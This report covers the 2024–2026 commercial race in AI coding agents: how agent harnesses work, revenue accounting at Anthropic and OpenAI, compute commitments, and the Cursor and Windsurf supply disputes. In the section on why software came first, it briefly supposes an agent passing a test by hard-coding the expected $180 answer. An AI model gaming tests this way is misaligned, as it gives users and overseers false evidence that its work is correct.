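# Commercial competition and the launch of AI coding agents, 2024–2026

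## What coding agents are, and what it means to hold one back

A coding agent is an AI system that is given a programming task and reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects it over many steps, without a person directing each step. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the agent Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed soon after with Codex, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*. Google, Microsoft and several startups sell competing products. By 2026 coding agents had become the largest new source of revenue for AI developers, who were releasing rival versions within weeks or days of one another.

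The same developers sometimes decide that a model is not safe enough to sell. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that OpenAI pulled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after finding that the model did not meet safety standards. A developer that waits may lose customers to competitors that don't, and people in the industry disagree about whether it is viable for any company to wait alone.

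### From suggested lines to whole tasks

Suppose a small online shop's software is meant to subtract 10 percent from any order above $100. A programmer has written a test, a short program that gives the code a $200 order and checks that it returns $180. The test fails because the code returns $200.

GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub introduced in 2021, helped with only a small part of the repair. The programmer read the error, found the faulty file and began to type a correction. Copilot then suggested how the line might continue, which the programmer could accept or ignore. AI code editors such as Cursor went further by building a model into the program in which people write software. The programmer could describe the fault in a sentence and have the model propose changes to several files, but usually still had to run the test and report any new error. These editors later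 gained agents of their own, so code editors and coding agents are no longer sharply distinct.

With a coding agent, the programmer types "fix the failing tests" and waits. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses this instruction as an example and lists six likely steps. The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. In the shop's case, the search would lead to the discount rule, where someone had typed 1000 instead of 100. If the tests failed again, the agent would use the new error message to make another attempt.

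A language model only produces text, so a second program, which engineers call the harness, has to read and edit files and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder. The model may respond with a tool request, such as a command to display a file. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool request. The model can return that message even if its work is wrong.

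Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a user's request. Each call lengthens the prompt, so the total text sent to the model grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Suppose the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) and each step adds 1,000. Ten requests to the model then involve 145,000 tokens of input, while a hundred involve 5.95 million, or 41 times as many. Developers can reuse the computation already done on the unchanged beginning of the prompt. Bolin says this makes the computation needed to run the model grow in proportion to the length of the conversation.

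Even with that saving, a long agent run uses a model far more than a short chat does. Many customers pay by use, so under this consumption pricing, longer runs bring the developer more money. Anthropic's 2025 revenue included about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus the company had to file before selling shares to the public.

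How closely a person supervises a coding agent depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In recent versions, terminal sessions start by default in a different mode, where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. The program saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but according to Anthropic's guide, these copies cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases. OpenAI also runs Codex on its own servers. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that each task there gets its own isolated computing environment, so one person can start several at once. More than 60 percent of Codex users did so at some point in the day, by OpenAI's count. Customers pay for an agent that can run commands at length with little supervision,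 and that ability is also a large part of why a more capable agent can do more damage.

### Why software came first

Coding suits agents because a computer can check much of the work. An agent can run the shop's test and find out within seconds whether the code returns $180. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* tells users that the more quantitative the checks are, the more easily the model can verify its own output. A passing test is limited evidence, though, because it covers only the cases someone thought to include. An agent could pass the shop's test by writing code that returns $180 for every order.

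Without such tests, an agent's mistakes are harder to catch. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. He told Axios that the agent collected new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new paper with little prompting. He then hired a graduate student to audit the result by hand, who found that the agent had missed some of the data and coded some of it wrongly. Hall concluded that the work needed close supervision by someone at doctoral level. This is one anecdote, but the difficulty is easy to recognise, because no command checks for missing data the way a test checks for a wrong price.

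Programmers were also an easy group to reach. They already worked with text files and typed commands, they had tools for recording and reversing changes, and many of them habitually try new software. Consistent with this, OpenAI told Axios in 2026 that Codex had more than five million weekly users and that only about a fifth were office workers, although their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers.

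In a hypothetical case where a programmer's time costs an employer $100 an hour and a $5 agent run saves an hour of it, the employer has good reason to buy many runs. But if the programmer spends forty minutes checking the agent's work, the run saves only twenty minutes. Because of this checking, time saved is harder to measure than code produced.

### How the companies count their revenue

Until late 2026, AI developers mostly described their sales as run-rate revenue, which projects recent revenue over a whole year, usually by multiplying the latest month by twelve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead multiply four weeks of revenue by thirteen, and Anthropic adds twelve times its monthly subscription revenue. Recognised revenue, by contrast, is the amount a company books for a stated period under accounting rules.

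Recognised revenue and run-rate can differ widely for a company that grows quickly. If a startup sells $1 million of services in January, $2 million in February and so on up to $12 million in December, its recognised revenue for the year is $78 million. Its run-rate at the end of December is $144 million, which is December's sales multiplied by twelve. Both figures are correct, but the company earned only $78 million that year.

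Anthropic's figures show the same pattern. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) collected the company's announcements, which put its run-rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its recognised revenue for that year was nearly $4.6 billion. But the $9 billion was much too low as a forecast. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports from the public version of the filing that Anthropic recognised $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026 alone.

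Some observers distrusted the announced numbers. Willison argued that Anthropic had little reason to invent them, since it had given them to investors while raising money, and lying to those investors would be securities fraud. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a run-rate above $47 billion, or about $11.75 billion a quarter. In its filing, it later reported $11.6 billion for April to June, so the announced figure was about right for that quarter, though this doesn't show how long the pace will last.

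Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's is harder because the two companies count some sales differently. Many businesses buy AI models through an account they already hold with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which rent out computing power. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. When a customer spends $100 on Claude this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's fee as an expense, which accountants call gross reporting. In 2025 the fee averaged about $16 by Reuters' calculation. When a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI uses net reporting and records only its own share, which Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, puts at $20.

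Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on whether the developer is the principal in the sale or an agent (in the legal sense of an intermediary). The principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Microsoft's cloud.

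Estimates of the difference between gross and net reporting have been inconsistent. In April 2026 a source told Albergotti that gross reporting would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run-rate. In September a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would reduce Anthropic's figure by 6 to 10 percent. That estimate now looks low. Fees to sales partners, including the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The increase alone equals about 17 percent of Anthropic's revenue for those months. A cut of that size would lower Anthropic's July run-rate from $65 billion to roughly $54 billion.

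In late September several news outlets reported that OpenAI's run-rate was close to $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to about $50 billion and explained the higher figure as an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method. Business Today instead attributes it to investors adding 70 percent growth to an August figure of $40 billion. Under either explanation, OpenAI's September run-rate was below Anthropic's July figure by OpenAI's own accounting but above it when restated. Recognised revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion for Anthropic and, according to Ghosh in *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*, $6.7 billion for OpenAI, but the choice between gross and net accounting affects those totals too. Comparing a company's results with its own earlier ones is therefore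 safer than comparing them with its rival's.

### Ways of holding a model back

A developer can finish a model and delay its release. Its own staff may still be able to use the model, which is an advantage with a coding agent because they write software. Or the developer can give access only to selected organisations, such as those that repair security flaws. The developer then earns some revenue and learns something about how the model behaves in use before the general public gets access.

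Removing functions is a narrower measure. Everyone can buy the model, but the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, put a filter in front of it, or removed a tool, such as internet access, from the harness. This affects only customers who need the missing function, who may look for another product or a way around the block.

Slower training affects the next model but leaves the current one on sale, so customers may notice nothing for months. The developer still has bills to pay. Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It has also committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity, so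 it would still owe that money if it paused training. But a pause might free some chips for paying customers, whose demand, Anthropic says, has consistently exceeded its computing power.

Restraint can also be unilateral or conditional. A developer acts unilaterally when it holds back without any assurance that its rivals will do the same. A conditional commitment applies only if rivals also hold back, or lapses if they do not. One company can make both kinds of promise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger TheZvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will unilaterally accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will take the other steps in its proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models only if the whole industry does. A conditional promise protects a company from losing ground to its rivals, but several companies can make one sincerely and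 all go on as before, each waiting for the others. Formal models of technology races also examine this problem.

Four questions allow a comparison between one case and another:

- What did the developer hold back: a release, access for some users, particular functions, or training?
- For how long?
- What did it cost the developer?
- Who filled the gap?

Some of these questions are hard to answer. A delay has a clear length only if the developer had set a release date, and companies often keep such dates private. Cost includes lost sales, idle computing power and customers who leave for good, and a fast-growing company can suffer all three while its total revenue still rises. A rival's launch during a pause shows that customers had an alternative, but showing that the pause caused them to switch requires evidence of what they bought and whether they came back.

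## Claude Code: how an internal tool became Anthropic's main source of growth

Claude Code began as a side project by Boris Cherny, who then worked in an experimental division of Anthropic that he compares to Bell Labs, the research arm of the old American telephone monopoly. Cherny gave his co-workers access, and for months engineers across the company used the tool in their daily work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surprised and asked whether Cherny was forcing them to use it. Cherny said he had only needed to give them access, according to Ghaffary's February 2026 Bloomberg article, *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut*.

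Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a research preview, an early version still in development, and made it generally available in May. Ghaffary's article doesn't explain why Anthropic decided to sell the tool or mention anyone who argued for keeping it private. One reason to keep it private would have been that Anthropic's rivals employ programmers too, and a tool that speeds up programming is worth more to a company whose competitors lack it. Anthropic told Bloomberg that its engineers' productivity had grown 200 percent by one measure over six months of increasing Claude Code use. But GitHub Copilot and Cursor were already popular, so Anthropic could not have kept AI-assisted programming to itself, and its own staff could still use Claude Code after it went on sale.

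### How much of the growth came from Claude Code

By Anthropic's count, Claude Code reached a run-rate of $1 billion within six months of its release and more than $2.5 billion by 12 February 2026. The six months could start from the preview in February 2025 or from general availability in May, but May fits Anthropic's other figures better. In the February 2026 announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said that the run-rate had more than doubled since the start of the year, so it was probably no higher than about $1.25 billion in early January. If it had already reached $1 billion in August 2025, six months after the preview, it would have grown very little for the rest of the year.

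Anthropic's total run-rate was $14 billion on the day of that announcement, so Claude Code made up about 18 percent of it. The total had grown by roughly $5 billion since the end of December, and Claude Code accounted for at least $1.25 billion of that, or about a quarter. These are large amounts for a year-old product, but on these figures most of Anthropic's growth came from its other products.

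Much of that probably also came from coding. Anthropic sells access to Claude to companies that build it into their own programming tools, and this revenue doesn't depend on Claude Code. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025), a Romanian summary of a Reuters report, put the company's run-rate at $2 billion at the end of March 2025 and $3 billion at the end of May. Most of the money came from selling models to other businesses, and code generation was a key driver. Claude Code had only just become generally available, so demand for AI coding was raising Anthropic's sales before its own agent could have contributed much. Calling Claude Code the main source of growth is fair if the name means coding with Claude in general, but the published figures support a smaller claim for the product alone.

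News reports on Anthropic's prospectus split revenue into metered use and subscriptions, with no separate figure for Claude Code. An unconfirmed estimate puts the product's run-rate at $8 billion in May 2026. That would be 17 percent of the $47 billion that Anthropic announced for the whole company that month, about the same share as in February.

### Revenue, losses and the cost of computing

The company's total revenue is much better documented. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic recognised $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, and $386 million in 2024. Revenue then grew twelvefold in 2025. The table shows later revenue alongside the cost of compute (the rented or owned computing power used to train and run the models).

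| Period | Recognised revenue | Operating result | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | loss of about $8.1 billion | $7.33 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | loss of about $1.67 billion | about $3.4 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | profit of $0.97 billion | about $5.5 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | loss of $0.57 billion | about $9.8 billion |

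The costs for 2025 come from *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Reuters, 2026). The quarterly compute figures are approximate because they are calculated from half-year and nine-month totals. The 2026 accounts are unaudited.

Anthropic spent about two dollars on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 cents a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Its compute spending nearly quadrupled from $2.33 billion over that period, but its revenue grew fourteenfold. The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

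Headlines about the prospectus often gave a far larger loss, $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion came from non-cash accounting adjustments, including one for the convertible notes Anthropic had used to raise some of its money. These notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares, so they become more valuable when the shares do, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss. The operating loss for the same six months, $693 million, is a better measure of whether revenue from customers covered the cost of running the business.

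### Why longer runs earn more

Customers who pay by usage brought in 83 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times article. These customers spend money only while an agent is working, and how long it works depends a good deal on how much human attention it needs.

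Suppose an hour of agent work costs $5. A programmer who has to sit and approve every command can keep one agent busy for perhaps four hours a day, which earns the agent's developer $20. If the agent can work for 45 minutes without help, the same programmer can run four at once and check on them between other tasks, and may not feel any busier. Over an eight-hour day, that is 32 hours of agent work, which earns the developer $160.

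By early 2026, some users were letting Claude Code run for more than 45 minutes before stopping it, Anthropic told Bloomberg. Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, had at least four Claude Code agents running on his laptop while Ghaffary interviewed him.

Greater autonomy therefore raises sales directly, which matters for any decision to hold a model back. If a developer makes its coding agent stop more often to ask permission, it loses some billable work whenever the user is away. A similar restriction would reduce a chatbot's sales much less, because a chatbot already waits for its user. Extra checks could also increase sales if they persuade nervous customers to trust the agent with larger jobs.

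Willison repeats an anonymous consultant's claim, first published by Axios, that a client spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Nobody has confirmed the story, and it would be an extreme case. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, an analysis written for corporate buyers, notes that some organisations had already cut back because of consumption costs. They could do so quickly because most of this spending is not under long contracts. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes calls the revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual.

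When a customer pays a flat monthly fee, by contrast, a longer run uses more compute but earns Anthropic nothing extra, which gives the company a reason to cap how much subscribers can use. Anthropic lists changing usage limits among the risks in its prospectus, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

According to the same article, users of Claude's business plan who don't write code spend less than programmers do, averaging under $75 a month. Anthropic has tried to raise that spending with Claude Cowork, an agentic product for office work that it released as a research preview in January 2026. The company says people adopted Cowork faster than Claude Code at the same stage, although that doesn't show how much they spend on it.

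Better models can also reduce what a customer pays for each task. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. Customers would then have to run about 67 percent more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before. The company argues that they will, citing a model whose price it cut in November 2025. Quarterly revenue growth rose from 48 percent to 132 percent in the following quarter, but Claude Code also began growing rapidly that quarter, so the price cut may explain only a little of the increase.

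### Too few chips

Anthropic had not prepared for that much demand. Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter. Sustaining that rate for a year would require sales to roughly triple every quarter, compared with a quarterly rise of 78 percent for tenfold growth.

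Recognised revenue rose less steeply, by 132 percent in that quarter, or about 29-fold annualised. Amodei's figure is closer to the growth in run-rate revenue, which rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April. By both measures, growth was far above the plan.

If a company starts a quarter with no spare chips, adds 78 percent more and sees demand triple, it can serve only about 60 percent of that demand by the end. Anthropic's actual shortfall was probably different, since engineers can make models run more efficiently and the company could rent more machines. Its lost sales are also hard to estimate, because a programmer who reaches a usage limit might wait until the next morning or open a competing agent.

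Anthropic also used a growing share of its own product. Valued at the prices customers pay, its internal Claude usage rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026). In April that value passed the monthly cost of Anthropic's staff, excluding pay in shares. By September Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code. List prices overstate what this usage cost Anthropic to provide, but if customers were waiting for capacity at the time, those prices are a reasonable guide to the revenue the company gave up by using the capacity itself. Anthropic says it accepts this because each version of Claude helps to build the next.

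Anthropic rented computers at short notice to serve more customers quickly. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its total compute bill. Anthropic says this capacity costs significantly more than what it buys through multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company gives short-term compute as one of two main reasons for that quarter's operating loss. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

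### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, down from 144 percent in the quarter before. Growth had slowed even more by the end of the summer. The company's run-rate of $65 billion in July corresponds to about $16.3 billion a quarter, and it recognised $16.96 billion for July to September, so sales can't have risen much after July. Henry Blodget, who became known as a stock analyst during the dotcom boom, calculated that monthly growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September, according to The Irish Times.

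Anthropic cites the time of year as a factor. Programmers on holiday start fewer agents, and because so much of the revenue depends on usage, a quiet August reduces it immediately. The Financial Times counters that seasonal patterns usually appear in mature businesses, not ones growing this fast. There is too little history to settle the question, because Claude Code had been generally available for only one earlier summer, when rapid growth could easily have hidden a dip.

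Price cuts explain a small part of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise growth to 52 percent, still far below 144 percent. Nolan suggests that competitors' own price cuts may have put pressure on Anthropic. If so, some customers may also have switched to competitors, and the $600 million does not include the revenue lost from them.

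TheZvi puts more weight on the models. He says people disliked three successive releases, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, and that the way Anthropic retains user data for its Fable model caused further trouble. This is a commentator's impression of user opinion, without sales data to support it. Astra can't explain much of the quarter because OpenAI only began to release it in early September, but dissatisfaction with Anthropic's earlier models could have started sooner.

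The most worrying possibility for Anthropic is that most programmers who want a coding agent already have one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises this without endorsing it. If so, growth would have to come from longer agent runs or from other professions, where spending is still low. Strong revenue growth in the autumn would count against this. The investment research site Sacra gives a revenue run-rate of $80 billion for October, up 23 percent from July. But Anthropic left the October figure blank in the version of the prospectus it filed on 2 November, and nobody else has confirmed Sacra's number.

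### What the revenue paid for, and what it committed Anthropic to

In 2025 Anthropic's revenue covered 36 percent of its operating expenses, including training, research and computing, and investors' money covered the rest. In the first nine months of 2026 revenue covered 96 percent. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

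By the start of November, Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and some running until 2045. Its commitment to Google had risen to $121.3 billion, almost $7 billion more than in the previous week's version of the prospectus. Reuters had counted a total of $518 billion in a draft it saw in September, and the New York Times counted as much as $807 billion in October. New contracts explain some of the increase, but the counts may also differ in what they include, since the final cost of some agreements depends on conditions such as how much capacity the supplier delivers.

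Anthropic can't avoid paying at least $265.6 billion of the $895.4 billion, in fixed or minimum payments through June 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). That is about $66 billion a year over four years. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, these payments would take up nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing for salaries or the rest of the $895.4 billion. Understanding AI points out that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup what it has agreed to spend.

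In the short run Anthropic has more freedom than these totals suggest. About $69.8 billion of its commitments falls due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the company held $131.8 billion at the end of September, enough to pay that year's commitments without selling anything. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by going public in the largest share offering on record. Anthropic therefore has enough money to delay a model by a few months. Several years of slow growth would be much harder to withstand, because it has already ordered computers for customers it does not yet have.

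Anthropic can leave some of its contracts early. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a note for investors, describes an agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If demand fell, Anthropic could do so and save up to $15 billion a year. But SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, could also end it.

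## Cursor and Windsurf: startups that bought their models from competitors

Anthropic's early growth came largely from companies that built Claude into their own programming tools, of which Cursor became the best known. According to *Cursor* (Lekhi and Nguyen, 2025), four classmates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded its parent company, Anysphere, in 2022. They first tried to make AI tools for mechanical engineers, but found too little data to train on. They turned to programming because GitHub Copilot was improving slowly. They built AI into a copy of Microsoft's free code editor and launched the result in March 2023.

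By September 2025 Cursor's users could choose among 33 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. This choice was a selling point, since a programmer who bought Claude Code got only Anthropic's models. But it also made Cursor dependent on companies competing for the same customers.

### Growth to a $4 billion run-rate

The technology site Silicon Canals has collected Cursor's run-rates, as reported by the company and the press. The last column of the table shows the average monthly increase over each period.

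| Date | Run-rate | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | – |
| June 2025 | about $500 million | $80 million |
| November 2025 | over $1 billion | $100 million |
| February 2026 | over $2 billion | $330 million |
| June 2026 | about $4 billion | $500 million |

Cursor gave the November figure when it announced that it had raised $2.3 billion from investors. Bloomberg got the February figure from an unnamed person familiar with the business, and Forbes reported the June figure. That month, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts that price at 15 times annualised revenue, which fits the Forbes figure. However, Sacra may have relied on the Forbes report, and none of the run-rates came with audited accounts.

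The sale has made Cursor's revenue harder to follow. *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*, in The Business Times, reports that SpaceX's AI business, which now includes Cursor, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the three months to September 2026, but gives no separate figure for Cursor. That business also rents computing power to Anthropic and others, so its total revenue is a poor measure of how many programmers were paying for the editor.

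Cursor's early customers were mostly individual programmers and small teams. In early 2025 it began building a team to sell to large companies, and by the time its run-rate reached $2 billion, these customers provided about 60 percent of its revenue. This change made its revenue somewhat safer, because a company that has completed a security review and given thousands of employees access will probably take longer to leave than a programmer paying $20 a month.

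### The squeeze

A coding startup that pays a supplier each time a customer uses the model can lose more money as its revenue grows. In June 2025 Reuters, in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, cited four investor sources who said that Cursor and its smaller rival Windsurf both had negative gross margins, meaning that serving their customers cost more than those customers paid, even before research or marketing expenses. Reuters also reported that the cost of each query was rising and that none of the coding startups was yet profitable.

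Sacra later estimated Cursor's gross margin at about minus 20 percent, meaning the company spent about $120 for every $100 it took in. At a run-rate of $4 billion, it would lose about $800 million a year. This is an outside estimate, but it is consistent with what the investors had told Reuters a year earlier.

Agents made the problem worse. Suppose a startup charges $20 a month for up to 500 requests. If each request produces a short answer that costs the startup 3 cents, a customer who uses the whole allowance costs it $15. If each request instead sends an agent through dozens of files and costs 9 cents on average, the same customer costs $45. The product has improved, but the startup now loses $25 a month on every customer who uses the full allowance.

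The supplier can then sell a competing agent at a price the startup can't match. Suppose a month of heavy use costs the startup $40 at the supplier's list prices, but costs the supplier only $20 to provide. If both charge subscribers $30, the supplier makes $10 on each and the startup loses $10. The startup could ask for a bulk discount, but the supplier has less reason to grant one once the two are competing. In April 2026, the investor Tunguz argued that Cursor's dependence on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all had competing products, put pressure on its margins.

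A startup that buys its models from competitors can raise its prices, ration use or train its own model. In June 2025 Cursor in effect did the first two together. It had previously limited the number of requests each customer could make. According to Simplify, a job-search site that also summarises news about employers, Cursor changed its $20 plan to cover $20 of model use, at the rates developers charge for direct access to their models. This was enough for roughly 225 requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or about 9 cents each.

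The average request cost 9 cents, but costs varied widely. If an agent's work on a large program costs $2 per request, ten requests use up the month's allowance. Some customers ran out after a few prompts and faced unexpected charges. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for unexpected usage charges between 16 June and 4 July.

Cursor kept growing under the new pricing, and its run-rate doubled between June and November. Some customers may have left while others paid more, but the published figures don't separate these effects. Still, a company can evidently annoy many programmers with tighter limits and keep growing, at least while demand for AI coding tools is rising this fast.

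### Training a model of its own

Cursor already ran its own small models for narrow jobs, such as suggesting the next edit and merging an agent's changes into a file. In 2025 it hired researchers to train large ones, partly to pay its suppliers less. In October it released Composer, which Cursor rated above the best open-weight coding models but below the best models available. Cursor also had a setting that automatically chose a model for each task, so it could in principle use Composer for easier requests and pay Anthropic or OpenAI only for the hard ones.

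Matching the suppliers on the hard ones would have been far more expensive. By December 2025, Cursor had raised $3.4 billion in total, less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that year. Other coding startups had struggled with smaller attempts. Replit dropped its plan to train a model. Magic raised nearly $500 million and told investors to expect a frontier-level coding model in summer 2024, but it had launched no product by June 2025.

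According to Sacra, Cursor eventually declared a "state of emergency" and made training its own model the priority. Cursor's revenue was doubling every few months, so its managers probably did this because they believed the company could not keep buying models from competitors.

### Windsurf in 2025

Windsurf had a revenue run rate of about $50 million in mid-2025 and, like most coding startups at the time, relied on Anthropic's Claude models. It announced its first in-house models in May, but many programmers still wanted Anthropic's. That spring, OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for $3 billion.

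This meant that Anthropic, by selling Claude to Windsurf, would soon be selling it to OpenAI. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in late May, it gave Windsurf no direct access to the new models. In early June it also withdrew most of Windsurf's capacity for older Claude models, with less than five days' notice according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

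Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the models, and customers could connect their own Anthropic accounts. But its main supplier had cut it off over a proposed sale that never went through. OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired in July. On 11 July Google hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology without buying the company. News reports valued the deal at $2.4 billion.

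Three days later Cognition, the startup behind the coding agent Devin, bought what remained of Windsurf, including the product, brand and customers. Cognition said that Windsurf had $82 million in annual recurring revenue and full access to Claude again. Windsurf's product and customers were much the same in mid-July as in May, but its expected owner had changed, and Anthropic was willing to supply it again.

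### Cursor's sale to SpaceX

Cursor found a buyer, SpaceX, that could provide the computing power it lacked. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, the Musk company behind Grok, in February 2026, and in April it acquired an option on Cursor. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, the $10 billion would have consisted of a $1.5 billion cash break-up fee and $8.5 billion described as a deferred services fee. Even without a sale, Cursor stood to receive about three times as much as it had raised from investors.

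SpaceX used its option in June, paid in shares and completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. According to Fortune (2026), it wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex and similar products, and the two companies were already training a model together. Sacra says Cursor got access to xAI's computing clusters, where more than 700,000 chips were coming into service, while xAI got records of how programmers edit code and which suggestions they accept. Cursor had collected many such records, which are useful for training coding models.

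The sale made Cursor less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI for computing power and money, but it gave OpenAI a reason to stop supplying it. On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. Until the shutoff, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it had but get no new ones.

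OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. After Musk bought Twitter, which SpaceX now owns, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by training its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI added that it was now more accountable for how customers used Astra, its next and more dangerous model.

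Truell replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf in a similar position a year earlier, but this time its co-founder Tom Brown promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. SpaceX, Cursor's owner, could by then cancel its computing contract with Anthropic at short notice, which may have made Anthropic more careful not to offend it.

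OpenAI had more at stake than the 5 percent figure suggests. According to Simplify's summary of a Wired article, Cursor was among OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion in annualised revenue from it. That would equal a quarter of Cursor's run-rate in June. The 5 percent and $1 billion figures could both be right if traffic counts every small suggestion equally, since these suggestions cost very little and Cursor generated many of them with its own models. Cursor's use of OpenAI's models could also have fallen during the year.

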